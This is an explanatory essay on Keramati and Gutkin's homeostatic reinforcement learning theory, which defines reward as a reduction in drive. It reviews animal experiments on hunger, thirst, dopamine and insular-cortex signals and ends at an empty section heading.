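Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1969 experiment in which David McFarland tested whether relief from thirst rewards pigeons regardless of how the water reaches them. The birds first learned to peck a green key for water to drink. McFarland then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one. For some pigeons, the yellow key also delivered water to drink, and they soon switched to it, then pecked more slowly as their thirst faded. For the others, it sent the same amount of water through a tube into the stomach. These birds never switched to the yellow key, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

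*A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, which presents the first version of Keramati and Gutkin's theory, describes a similar result with milk. Rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but not for milk that went straight into their stomachs. The paper adds that stomach feeding fails as a reward only in some cases. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites a more recent study in which mice did learn to prefer fluids that rehydrated them.

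Saccharin is the opposite case, because rats work for it although it meets no need. Hull's theory also couldn't easily explain why animals eat and drink before they are short of anything, or why money or a light that predicts food is rewarding, since neither reduces a drive when it appears. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recounts that psychologists largely replaced drives with incentives, which attract an animal instead of relieving it, though the older idea still appears in neuroscience.

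### Reward as a reduction in distance

Keramati and Gutkin revived drive reduction by combining it with reinforcement learning. Their theory, homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning (HRRL), defines the reward $r$ that a learner normally takes as given. It easily accounts for money and the light, because value spreads backwards from food to whatever predicts food, as in any reinforcement learner.

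Let $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$ be the current values of an animal's bodily variables, such as its stored energy and the water in its body, and let $H^* = (h^*_1, \dots, h^*_N)$ be their set points. The drive is a measure of the distance between the two:

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h^*_i - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}, \qquad n > m > 1 .$$

An outcome $K$, such as a meal, changes the animal's state from $H$ to $H + K$. Its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

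$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K).$$

Suppose $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and the animal eats four units of food. If food is its only need, the drive is the square of the deficit.

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| 10 | 10 | 141 | 106 | 35 |

Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and it becomes a punishment once the animal is full. Thirst makes food less rewarding, because eating then meets a smaller share of the animal's total need.

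These effects depend on the exponents. With a single need, the drive is the deficit raised to the power $n/m$, so $n$ must exceed $m$ if hunger is to make food more valuable. With $m = n = 2$ the drive is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and the four units would be worth 4 at a deficit of 10 and also at a deficit of 5. The exponent $m$ must exceed 1 for thirst to matter, since at $m = 1$ the contributions of the separate needs simply add up. (Yoshida and colleagues swap the letters $m$ and $n$ in the formula, so they write the same condition as $m > n > 1$.)

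Experiments support each effect. When each food reward requires more lever presses than the last, rats keep going for longer if they are hungrier or if the rewards are larger. Calcium deprivation reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The formula also produces an aversion to risk. At a deficit of 10, four guaranteed units are worth 64, while an even chance of eight units or none is worth only 48 on average, because the second four units add less reward than the first four.

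Keramati and Gutkin chose the shape of the function to produce these patterns, so the patterns don't independently confirm the theory. Very large outcomes provide a better test. Several earlier models multiplied the size of an outcome by the animal's level of deprivation, so a larger outcome always gave more reward. In HRRL, the reward rises only until the animal reaches its set point, then falls. In the example above, an animal with a deficit of 5 would gain 25 from five units of food, nothing from ten, and −24 from twelve.

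HRRL also predicts how an animal responds when its lever suddenly delivers an eighth of a gram of food instead of a gram. An HRRL agent first waits as long as usual before pressing, because it still expects a gram. It then gets too little to reach its set point, so it presses in a quick burst before settling to a new steady rate. A simple feedback controller, which presses whenever its state falls below the set point, would go straight from the old steady rate to the new one.

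The formula adds a food deficit to a water deficit as if they were measured in the same units. It therefore needs a common scale that sets, for example, how large a change in blood concentration counts for as much as one degree of body temperature. This scale strongly affects what an animal does when it is both thirsty and cold. Evolution presumably set it, but the theory doesn't specify it.

A learner that uses this reward has to keep track of its body as well as its surroundings. If an elephant distinguished ten levels of hunger, ten levels of thirst and a hundred places, it would have 10,000 combinations to learn about, and Keramati and Gutkin concede that learning them all separately is impractical. A world model could help. Yoshida and colleagues suggest a learner that knows how its body changes but has to learn about its surroundings, since people can predict when they will next be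 hungry even in a city they have never visited.

### Does collecting reward keep the body stable?

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which collects as much of this reward as possible also stays as close as possible to its set point, provided it discounts the future. Suppose the animal begins with drive $D_0$ and reaches its set point after $w$ steps, so that $D_w = 0$. Each step brings a reward of $D_t - D_{t+1}$, and the animal multiplies rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. The total is

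$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) \;=\; D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{w-1}\gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

We can check this by collecting the terms for each deviation. $D_1$ appears as $-D_1$ in the first step and $+\gamma D_1$ in the second, which add up to $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. The terms in $D_2$ add up to $-\gamma(1-\gamma)D_2$, and so on. The animal can't change $D_0$, and $1-\gamma$ is positive when $\gamma$ is below 1, so the path with the most discounted reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of later deviations.

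For example, an animal might have a deficit of 10, a drive equal to the square of the deficit, and a discount factor of 0.9. If it halves the deficit and then removes it, its rewards are 75 and 25, which total 97.5 after discounting. If it first lets the deficit grow to 15 and then removes it, its rewards are −125 and 225, which give a lower total of 77.5.

The result fails at $\gamma = 1$ because each intermediate drive is added once and subtracted once. The sum reduces to $D_0 - D_w$, which is 100 for both paths. An animal that didn't discount would therefore have no preference between going straight to its set point and nearly starving on the way.

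Keramati and Gutkin took this as a reason why animals discount future rewards. A reviewer for eLife, which published the paper with its reviews, thought the problem arose only from their formalism and that the unpredictability of the future was a likelier reason for discounting. Keramati and Gutkin then withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation.

The algebra favours the reviewer. Yoshida and colleagues mention a connection with reward shaping, a technique in which a programmer adds extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The HRRL reward splits into two parts:

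$$D_t - D_{t+1} \;=\; (D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}) \;-\; (1-\gamma)D_{t+1}.$$

The discounted sum of the first part is always $D_0$, whatever path the animal takes to its set point, so this part is shaping. Only the second part, a penalty for being away from the set point, affects which path is best. An animal that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would prefer the same paths, and even without discounting it would still prefer to stay near its set point. The need to discount therefore comes from defining reward as a change in drive. That definition has the advantage of giving the animal positive feedback as soon as its drive falls, even if it is still far from its set point.

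The reviewers also complained that the equivalence follows from the definitions. It does, but that doesn't make the result useless, because it wasn't obvious that a reward for improvement would also minimise deviation along the way. The equivalence doesn't show that the rewards in an animal's brain have this form, which experiments would have to test.

The reviewer who objected to the argument about discounting also pointed out that some of the paths in the comparison are impossible. An animal whose body heats up to 45°C can't recover, so it can't usefully learn that such states are bad by visiting them. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that knew nothing at first and could move their internal state up or down by one unit at a time. These agents are unlikely to stray far, because a long run of steps in the same direction is improbable by chance, and an agent that returns to a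 state it has left before has already learned that moving further away was punishing. One agent that started 30 units from the set point never went beyond 40 in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61. This is reassuring only if death lies well beyond 61 units and no single action can carry the animal that far. Eating a single poisonous berry can, so animals probably need some inborn aversions as well.

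### Warming up before the cold

An animal that shivers while it is still warm pushes its temperature away from the set point, which Hull's theory would count as making things worse. An HRRL learner also takes account of the deviations that would come later. Keramati and Gutkin's first paper works out the simplest case, in which a cue warns the animal that its temperature will soon fall by $\ell$ degrees and the animal can warm itself by $k$ degrees in advance. Its deviation is then $k$ above the set point before the cold arrives and $\ell - k$ below it afterwards, so the best choice is the one that minimises

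$$D(k) + \gamma D(\ell - k).$$

If the drive is the square of the deviation, the best amount of warming $k$ is $\gamma\ell/(1+\gamma)$, which is close to half of the expected fall $\ell$ when $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. For a fall of two degrees, warming up by one degree gives a drive of 1 before the cold and 1 after it, while doing nothing gives 0 before and 4 after. At $\gamma = 1$ the rewards again cancel, and the animal has no reason to prefer one amount of warming over another.

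The main experimental case comes from rats given ethanol, which lowers their body temperature. In a study published in 1980, Mansfield and Cunningham injected rats with ethanol every day for eight days, each time after a distinctive cue, and measured their temperature every half hour for two hours. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the drop shrank each day and was gone by the eighth. On the ninth day the rats got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm up when the cue appeared. After four days of the cue without ethanol, this response had weakened, and ethanol cooled the rats more again.

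Keramati and Gutkin simulated this with agents that could respond to the cue either by starting a gradual rise in temperature or by doing nothing. An hour later the ethanol lowered their temperature. Each action's value was the discounted sum of the changes in drive over the next 24 hours. Doing nothing led to the larger deviation, so the agents came to choose the warming response, and when the ethanol didn't come they overheated as the rats had. Keramati and Gutkin set the model's free parameters using the eight training days and kept them fixed to predict the later ones, so the match is stronger evidence than a fit to all the data would be. But the warming response was one of only two options the agents had from the start, so the simulation explains only how a rat could learn when to use it.

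Other experiments confirm that this tolerance depends partly on learning. *Pavlovian* theories, which treat it as a conditioned reflex, predict that a surprising event should disrupt it. In *Attenuation of ethanol tolerance by a novel stimulus*, researchers flashed a bright strobe light at rats whose temperature no longer fell at all after ethanol, and their temperature dropped sharply. A purely physical change, such as breaking down ethanol faster, wouldn't explain the drop.

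Not every cue can trigger tolerance, though. In *Taste cues control ethanol-induced conditioned taste avoidance but not conditioned tolerance*, Cunningham and Hallett gave rats one flavour before ethanol and another before harmless salt water, 16 times each. The rats learned to avoid the flavour that came before ethanol and became tolerant to ethanol, but the flavour did not affect their tolerance. HRRL doesn't explain this. ItGives no reason why a flavour that reliably predicts a fall in temperature should work less well than any other cue, so the brain must restrict which cues can trigger which responses.

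HRRL also predicts that an animal could learn to anticipate voluntarily, such as by pressing a lever for warmth when it gets a warning of cold. The animal can also accept a deviation after a disturbance has begun. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which the body lets its temperature rise for a while because this helps to end an infection. A learner that minimised only its present drive would not accept that rise in temperature.

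### Taste as an estimate of nutrition

Food can take hours to change the body, which is too late to teach an animal which lever or which tree was responsible. Dopamine neurons, however, respond to unexpected food at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain uses taste, smell and other sensations from the mouth to estimate what the food will do. Writing $\hat K$ for the estimate,

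$$r(H, \hat K) = D(H) - D(H + \hat K).$$

The reward depends on the estimated effect $\hat K$, while the body's state changes by the true effect $K$. The estimate could be innate, or the animal could learn it from the later effects of each food.

This explains the behavior of McFarland's pigeons. Water that went straight to the stomach had no taste, so the estimate was zero and the birds had no reason to peck, but it still filled them up. When McFarland varied how much of the water came through the tube and how much the birds drank, they stopped pecking after the same total amount. In the simulation, an agent that tasted only half of its water also stopped at the same total but took longer to reach it, because each peck seemed less valuable. Keramati and Gutkin predict the same delay in animals.

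This account also explains why a hungry rat would keep wanting saccharin, which tastes of energy it doesn't contain. The rat would overestimate saccharin's value, and eating it would leave the rat just as hungry as before. The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable assumes that the animal's estimate is right on average, so it doesn't apply to this kind of mistake.

A mistaken estimate doesn't explain why people go on eating cake when they are full. In fact it predicts the opposite. If someone at their set point overestimates the energy in a slice, the slice should seem even more excessive. For overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a separate bonus $T$, which is positive for very palatable foods and doesn't depend on need:

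$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K) + T.$$

When the drive is the square of the deviation, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$. In the earlier example, four units of food were worth −16 to an animal at its set point. With a bonus of 32, they would be worth 16, and the animal would behave as if its set point were four units higher. The bonus has a larger effect when each portion contains less nutrition, because the animal gets the bonus with every portion. In simulations, agents settled at the set point with ordinary food and above it with palatable food of the same energy content.

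This describes overeating but doesn't really explain it. Keramati and Gutkin base the bonus on evidence that palatable foods stimulate the brain's opioid and dopamine systems even after an animal has eaten enough. That evidence is a reason to include a bonus, but a theory that includes a reward unrelated to need is no longer purely a theory of drive reduction.

### Are there any set points?

The theory also assumes that each variable has a set point, but some physiologists doubt that body weight has one. In the settling-point view, weight stabilises because opposing processes balance, so nothing in the animal needs to represent a target. For instance, a heavier animal uses more energy, so on a given diet an animal's weight rises only until it burns as much as it eats. On a richer diet it settles at a higher weight. Berridge assesses both ideas, among other concepts of motivation, in an earlier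 review, *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004).

Byrnes makes a similar point about AgRP neurons, a well-studied group in the hypothalamus that promotes hunger. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, while hormones from the full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their output affects pain tolerance and heat production as well as the desire to eat. He accepts that this is feedback control, but can't find a clear set point in it or a component that compares the current state with a set point.

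Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. If a system of opposing processes settles at a stable state, we can define an energy function that is lowest there and use it as the drive. One of their reviewers doubted that the body works this way, because the route it takes can matter and its stable states can change. A system that keeps cycling, as many hormone levels do every day, doesn't settle at a single lowest-energy state.

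Even where such a function exists, the reply only partly succeeds. It shows that an observer can describe a settling point as a set point, but HRRL also requires the brain to produce a reward that depends on the distance from that point. If an animal's weight is stable only because it burns as much as it eats, its brain may have no signal that tracks this distance, and so no way to calculate the reward. Thirst is a safer case for the theory than body weight, because the neurons that detect concentrated blood provide a signal that grows with the deviation.

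Yoshida and colleagues let other processes move the set point, and Keramati and Gutkin had suggested that a set point that shifts with experience might explain obesity and drug addiction. A movable set point makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because any weight an animal maintains could be its set point unless researchers can measure the set point independently.

### Pleasure without a deficit

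Byrnes was arguing against the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, which treats emotions as the error signals of feedback loops and happiness as the correction of an error. He objects that angry people don't generally act to reduce their anger and often look for more reasons to be angry, while anxious people dwell on what might go wrong. This is a good argument against the blog's theory, but it doesn't affect HRRL, which defines reward without treating emotions as errors.

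Byrnes's argument about pleasure is more relevant. He describes pleasure as a signal that something good is happening, and correcting a bodily imbalance as one important example. Eating when hungry does correct an error, but explaining the pleasure of a beautiful view or a joke in the same way requires supposing that the person had a shortage of views or laughter. Byrnes considers such explanations close to tautological. His account avoids inventing deficits, but it doesn't explain what makes the other things good. HRRL at least explains this for food and water.

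Curiosity and play are also hard to explain by bodily needs, since a rat that explores instead of eating stays hungry. *Motivated behaviour*, a textbook chapter from the University of Sussex, says that human motivation is often not regulatory. Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system, and call novelty and social rewards a key challenge.

In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues offer two ways forward. One is to combine HRRL with intrinsic motivation, a machine learning method that rewards an agent for reaching unexplored states or encountering things it failed to predict. They regard HRRL and intrinsic motivation as complementary, since an animal that has found water still has to explore to find food. This is sensible and fits the simulations by Singh and colleagues in which a large bonus for trying neglected actions helped a bird find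 worms. But it adds curiosity as a separate reward rather than deriving it from a bodily deficit.

They also suggest extending the idea of a set point. They cite a proposal that people's financial goals work as set points for money, and evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus track an animal's social state much as others track its physical needs. For this to be more than a new name for wanting something, the supposed need should behave like hunger in the formula. Deprivation should make the reward more valuable, getting the reward should make further amounts less valuable, and too much should be unpleasant. Company may well meet these conditions, since people can have too little or too much of it. Money seems less likely to, because few people dislike having more than they planned.

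## How do hunger and thirst signals act on learning and prediction?

Keramati and Gutkin propose that reward comes from reducing a bodily need. If so, the brain needs a signal that rises with the need, and the animal should learn from a fall in that signal. The best-studied candidates, both in mice, are AgRP neurons in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus, which become active when the animal is short of energy, and excitatory neurons in the thirst-sensing subfornical organ.

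Researchers can control either group by optogenetics. They give one type of neuron a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light from an optical fibre in the brain to switch the cells on or off. Mice that have just eaten their fill eat voraciously when AgRP neurons are on, and mice that have had plenty of water drink voraciously when the subfornical neurons are on. When Zimmerman and colleagues kept mice without water overnight and then silenced the subfornical neurons, the mice didn't drink. They began drinking avidly an average of about two minutes after the silencing stopped. Silencing the same neurons in hungry mice had no effect on how much they ate.

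### Learning from relief

Hunger could make an animal eat by making food more attractive, or by being unpleasant, so that the animal learns to do whatever ends it. Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, tested for the second effect. Mice avoided activation of their AgRP hunger neurons, and they came to prefer flavours and places that had been paired with silencing these neurons. Activating thirst neurons also taught mice to avoid whatever accompanied it.

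Silencing the hunger neurons supplied no energy, so the preference must have come from the change in their activity. This result is close to Hull's drive-reduction theory, and it suggests how a fixed circuit could give value to a flavour that genes can't specify, since learning can attach value to any flavour present when the hunger signal falls.

Betley and colleagues measured avoidance and preference. They did not directly measure whether AgRP activity feels unpleasant to a mouse, as hunger does to a person, but this is a reasonable inference from the behavior.

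### Hunger neurons fall quiet before the first bite

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, found that the activity of AgRP neurons declines before a meal starts. This suggests that the neurons don't simply measure a shortage of energy, because their activity would then decline slowly as the meal is digested. The study used fibre photometry, in which neurons make a protein that glows more brightly as they become more active and an optical fibre collects the light.

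In mice that had fasted overnight, a pellet of ordinary chow reduced the AgRP signal by 37% within five minutes. Most of the drop took about 20 seconds, and 96% of it was complete by the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had almost no effect. Peanut butter reduced the signal by 54%, and it also affected mice that weren't hungry, whose neurons did not respond to chow.

The size of the fall depended on whether the mice could reach the food. Peanut butter in a container that let the mice see and smell it but not reach it reduced the signal by 39% after two minutes, somewhat less than accessible peanut butter did. When the peanut butter was hidden under the cage, where the mice could only smell it, the signal fell by 12% and returned to normal within eight minutes. Removing chow after two minutes also reversed the fall, but the signal rose much more slowly than it had fallen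 (a time constant of 258 seconds, compared with 15).

The mice responded to food the first time the researchers presented it, without any training. They had already eaten chow and encountered peanut butter in their home cages, so their responses to those foods aren't good evidence that the response is innate. Chocolate is a better test because it was new to them. They also responded to chocolate on the first trial, but the response took about 40 seconds, compared with 17 by the fourth trial. Some inborn or generalised response to food smells was probably present from the start, and learning made it faster.

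Photometry averages the activity of many cells, so it could miss a minority that behaves differently. Recordings of electrical impulses from individual neurons avoid this problem. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* describes an AgRP neuron whose firing dropped sharply once a hungry mouse began to drink liquid food.

### Thirst neurons wait for water in the mouth

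The activity of subfornical neurons also changes too quickly to be a response to changes in the blood. In mice that had gone without water overnight, it began to fall at the first lick, stopped falling whenever the mouse paused, and reached its normal level just as the mouse stopped drinking. Zimmerman and colleagues found that the concentration of the blood still hadn't changed five minutes after the mice got water.

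Unlike AgRP neurons, these neurons didn't respond to the sight of water or to a cue the mice had learned to associate with it. Licking an empty bottle several hundred times didn't reduce the neurons' activity either. Cold liquid reduced it more per lick than warm liquid did, and cold, dry metal in the mouth also reduced it, which may be why sucking ice relieves thirst in people.

The response to the metal shows that a misleading cue can reduce the circuit's activity, but the circuit can also correct for such cues. When mice drank salt water, which would make their blood more concentrated, the activity at first fell as it did with fresh water, then rose again after about a minute. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that a sensor in the gullet or stomach signals how salty the liquid is.

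Eating had the opposite effect, raising subfornical activity as soon as hungry mice began a meal. The activity levelled off within 15 minutes, before the food had made their blood more concentrated. Silencing these neurons greatly reduced how much the mice drank with the meal.

### What the neurons measure

A thirst neuron that measured only the blood would keep a mouse drinking for tens of minutes after it had swallowed enough. The results make more sense if the signal $s$ is roughly

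$$s = d - \hat{k},$$

where $d$ is the present deficit and $\hat{k}$ is the correction to expect from water that the mouse has swallowed but not absorbed. (The formula is a simplification, and the experiments don't establish that the brain subtracts anything so neatly.) Suppose a mouse has a deficit of 10 and drinks 10 units. The signal falls from 10 to 0 while the blood is as concentrated as before. As the water is absorbed, $d$ and $\hat{k}$ shrink together, so the signal stays at 0. With salt water, $\hat{k}$ rises for a minute and then falls back. A meal makes $\hat{k}$ negative, because it will use up water, and the mouse becomes thirsty in advance.

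The signal falls within seconds of a useful action, so this fall is close to the early estimate of a drink's effect that Keramati and Gutkin's theory requires. It is less certain whether the fall is itself the reward for drinking, because these experiments manipulated drinking and not what the mice learned from it.

The brain's other controls over water balance rely on different evidence. *Neurons Anticipate Body's Response to Food and Water* (Neuroscience News, 2016) reports that neurons that release the water-saving hormone vasopressin reduce their activity within seconds of a cue that predicts water. The same neurons respond to eating, but not to a cue that predicts food. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes two separate circuits that adjust vasopressin in response to eating and drinking before the blood changes. So thirst-related neurons don't all seem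 to share one forecast of the body's water balance.

For hunger, $\hat{k}$ would have to include food that the mouse hasn't eaten. Chen and colleagues suggest that this stops the mouse searching once it has found food. They point out that AgRP activation affects foraging and willingness to work for food, both of which are pointless when food is within reach. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* discusses another possibility, that detecting food begins to suppress appetite before a meal. Keeping AgRP neurons active when food appears could help to distinguish these explanations. The mouse should keep searching if the first is right, and overeat if the second is.

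### Why does the mouse still eat?

Activating AgRP neurons makes mice eat, but in an ordinary meal the neurons are nearly quiet before eating begins. Chen and colleagues doubt that the main explanation is a small subgroup that stays active and drives the eating, because they also saw activity fall in AgRP fibres that run to a nearby region known to be important for feeding.

Their alternative explanation is that mice learn from experience to eat the food they find, because finding it relieves hunger for a while but the hunger comes back if they don't eat. The reversal after the researchers removed the food fits this explanation. It would be harder to apply the explanation to a newborn animal, which has to feed before it has had much chance to learn.

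*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* supports a third explanation, in which the activity of AgRP neurons has an effect that continues after the activity stops. Researchers stimulated the neurons before food was available, then offered food. The mice came to prefer flavours and foods that had followed the stimulation, and a single pairing was enough to make them overeat the food later. Free access to that food, but not to a different one, eliminated the extra appetite for it.

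Relief doesn't easily explain this, because the stimulation ended before the food arrived, so the relief came too early to reward eating. A lasting effect of the stimulation seems to have made the food more rewarding. This needn't contradict Betley and colleagues, because a state can be unpleasant while it lasts and still increase the value of what comes next. But it means a fall in AgRP activity can't be the whole reward for eating. The same study found no comparable lasting effect for thirst neurons. Such an effect may be unnecessary for thirst, since these neurons remain active until the mouse has drunk enough.

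AgRP neurons also affect what mice learn about places. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*, mice that had lost most of these neurons soon after birth did poorly in two mazes where they had to remember where food was. They did normally in a swimming maze and in a test of learned fear, so they didn't have a general problem with memory. However, they may have been less interested in the food, which could also explain their poor performance. Briefly stimulating AgRP neurons produced lasting changes in neurons they connect to, including some in regions involved in cognition, which is some further evidence for an effect on memory.

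*Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* reports that silencing these neurons can also help learning, an effect in the same direction as the relief that Betley and colleagues found. If both activating and silencing the neurons can help, the change from hungry to less hungry may matter more than the level of activity at any one moment.

### Dopamine and the body's needs

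The experiments so far do not connect the hypothalamus to the dopamine neurons that signal errors in predicting reward. If a need changes how rewarding something is, it should also change the dopamine response. Cone and colleagues tested this in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals* (2016) by measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of rats given a strong salt solution. Rats normally dislike such a solution but want it when they are short of sodium.

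The dopamine response to the salt itself changed with the rats' need, whether or not they had tasted salt in that state before. The response to a cue that predicted salt was different. It developed only after the rats had had a lot of experience of the salt while they needed it, and from then on it appeared only when they were short of sodium. (In another salt-depletion experiment, which belongs with the question of how learned values change, rats' behaviour towards a cue changed without any such experience.)

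The difference makes sense if the taste of salt has a partly innate connection to bodily need and an arbitrary cue doesn't. In that case, the cue triggers a dopamine response only after learning, though the body can then strengthen or weaken that response.

In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (2022), Grove and colleagues recorded from individual dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Many of these neurons tracked changes in a mouse's hydration tens of minutes after it drank, and others responded to nutrients in the gut. Information about fluid balance reached the area through the hypothalamus, so thirst signals can influence dopamine by at least one route.

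The researchers then separated the sensation of a fluid in the mouth from its later effects. Mice quickly learned to prefer the fluid that rehydrated them, even though only its later effect distinguished it. The mice didn't learn this if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank. In contrast, McFarland's pigeons had not learned to peck for water that went straight into the stomach. One possible reason is that the mice could associate the later effect with a fluid in their mouths, while the pigeons had only a coloured key.

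### Learning from an effect that comes much later

A half-hour delay is a serious problem for a learning rule that credits whatever the animal has just done, because by then a mouse may have groomed, slept and walked around its cage.

In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (2025), Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues describe how the brain might link a food to the illness it later causes. Mice readily blame a new flavour for later sickness but tend not to blame a familiar one. The researchers compared activity across the brain and found that a network in the amygdala responded more when the flavour was new. This was true when the mice drank, when they felt ill, and when they tasted the flavour again.

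In mice, stimulating hindbrain cells that signal sickness reactivated the amygdala neurons that had represented a recent flavour. The more strongly a neuron was reactivated, the more its response to that flavour had grown when the mice tasted it later. The brain may therefore overcome the delay between tasting a food and feeling sick by reactivating its representation of the flavour when the sickness signal arrives, which brings the two close enough in time for ordinary learning.

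The evidence linking reactivation to later learning is partly correlational. To show that reactivation causes the learning, an experimenter would have to block reactivation without blocking the sickness signal. Animals may also learn about a food's good effects through a different mechanism. An animal may have only one chance to learn about a poisonous food, but it can learn about a nourishing one slowly, over many meals.

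These results bear on the estimate $\hat{k}$, because the brain can adjust its hunger and thirst signals in advance only if it has some estimate of what a food or fluid will do. It could use delayed feedback to correct that estimate. An animal that could not learn from its gut would have to rely on whatever its tongue was built to detect, and would keep treating saccharin as a source of energy.

### A separate signal for the state of the body

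Hunger neurons can go quiet while the body still needs food, so their activity alone can't show what state the body is in. The insular cortex receives signals from the internal organs, which makes it an obvious place to look for that information. Lab Manager's *Scientists Reveal a Key Link between Brain Circuits Governing Hunger and Cravings* describes an earlier experiment by the neuroscientist Yoav Livneh and his colleagues, in which the insula of a hungry mouse responded to pictures that predicted food but stopped responding to them once the mouse was full. Activating the hunger neurons, called AgRP neurons, in full mice restored the response.

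AgRP activity might have this effect by shifting the whole insula into the activity pattern it has during hunger, or only by changing how the insula responds to food cues. In *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020) distinguished between these explanations by imaging insula neurons during hunger and thirst and separating the ongoing pattern of activity from the brief response to a cue.

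One simple way to think about such patterns is to treat the activity of $N$ neurons as a point $x$ in a space with $N$ dimensions. Let $x_H$ be the typical point when the mouse is hungry and $x_S$ the typical point when it is full. Then

$$p = \frac{(x - x_H)\cdot(x_S - x_H)}{\lVert x_S - x_H\rVert^2}$$

gives the position of the current pattern along the line between them, with 0 for hungry and 1 for full. As a mouse eats, $p$ should rise from 0 to 1.

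Therapy Toronto's *Study looks at how the brain assesses and predicts physiological states* reports that ongoing activity in the insula moved gradually from the hungry pattern to the full one over hours. This shift followed the body's return to normal rather than changes in the mouse's behaviour, and Livneh adds that it didn't depend on how aroused the mouse was. When a hungry mouse saw a cue for food, the activity jumped towards the full pattern for a few seconds and then went back. Experiments with thirst and water gave nearly the same result, but Medical Xpress' *Researchers demonstrate how the brain assesses and predicts physiological states* (2020) reports that the patterns for hunger and thirst were quite different, so the insula could keep track of both needs at once.

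In the study's most informative experiments, the researchers created artificial hunger by activating AgRP neurons in mice that had eaten enough, and artificial thirst by activating subfornical neurons in mice that had drunk enough. Cues made these mice seek food or water again, but the ongoing activity in their insula still matched a fed or hydrated state.

| | Natural hunger | Artificial hunger |
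|---|---|---|
| Body | Short of energy | Has eaten enough |
| AgRP neurons | Active | Active |
| Does a cue lead to food seeking? | Yes | Yes |
| Ongoing activity in the insula | Hungry pattern | Full pattern |
| Brief effect of a food cue | Towards the full pattern | Beyond the full pattern |

The brain has at least two kinds of signal that are easy to confuse because both can be called hunger. AgRP activity can make a mouse seek food regardless of whether its body needs any. Slow activity in the insula tracks the state of the body and does not depend on what the mouse is seeking. The two signals usually match, so only an experiment that makes them differ can show that they are separate.

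Mark Andermann, one of the study's senior researchers, described the insular activity as "independent of the hypothalamus". This is right about the slow activity, at least when researchers activate these particular neurons, but it would be misleading if applied to the cue responses. Livneh and colleagues traced the circuits and concluded that the insula combines signals from the organs with signals from the amygdala about food or water that is about to arrive, and that the hypothalamus controls whether the amygdala's signals get through. Hunger and thirst signals from the hypothalamus therefore affect what the insula predicts without changing how it represents the body's current state.

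The amygdala's role in this fits Byrnes's proposal that it contains learned predictors of bodily reactions, but the study doesn't test his more specific claims about how those predictors learn.

### Is the cue response a prediction?

The patterns, their timing and the mice's behaviour are measurements. The claim that the insula "simulates" a future state is an interpretation, and the artificial hunger results don't settle it. Another meal would take a mouse that has already eaten enough past fullness, so a forecast should move beyond the full pattern, as the activity did. But a cue that simply added the same burst of activity every time would do this too. For example, a burst of 0.8 would move the activity from $p = 0$ to 0.8, or from $p = 1$ to 1.8.

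Researchers could learn more by teaching mice that one cue means a large meal and another a small one. A signal that forecasts the body's state should change more after the cue for the large meal. Greater excitement about more food could also produce this difference, but using foods that mice like equally and that differ in energy might rule that out.

Andermann and his colleagues also hypothesised that the size of the shift predicts how rewarding the food will be. This fits drive reduction in a hungry mouse, because a large shift towards fullness would mean a large reduction in need. It fits less well in a full mouse. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, food that takes an animal past its set point is a punishment, yet full mice with artificial hunger sought it. If the insula supplied the bodily state in that formula, the food's value would have been negative. Either the mice's need came from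 the hypothalamus rather than the insula, or the brain uses the size of the shift regardless of whether it takes the animal past its set point.

*Cellular activity in insular cortex across seconds to hours*, a 2021 review of insular recordings, presents prediction of future bodily states only as a heuristic model that may reconcile several apparent conflicts between experiments.

In the preprint *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis*, Litvak, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a brief burst of activity in the insula just before a meal begins. They found that this burst was essential for releasing insulin in anticipation of the meal, and for normal insulin, blood sugar and fat levels afterwards. If the result holds up, it is a good example of allostasis involving the cortex, and it means that insula activity before a meal affects the liver after it.

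The finding that the burst is essential is stronger evidence about control than about prediction. A burst that always triggered the same amount of insulin would also be essential, but would require no estimate of the coming meal. The evidence for prediction would be much stronger if the burst differed between sugary and fatty meals, and the insulin differed with it.

### From the mouse insula to the human cortex

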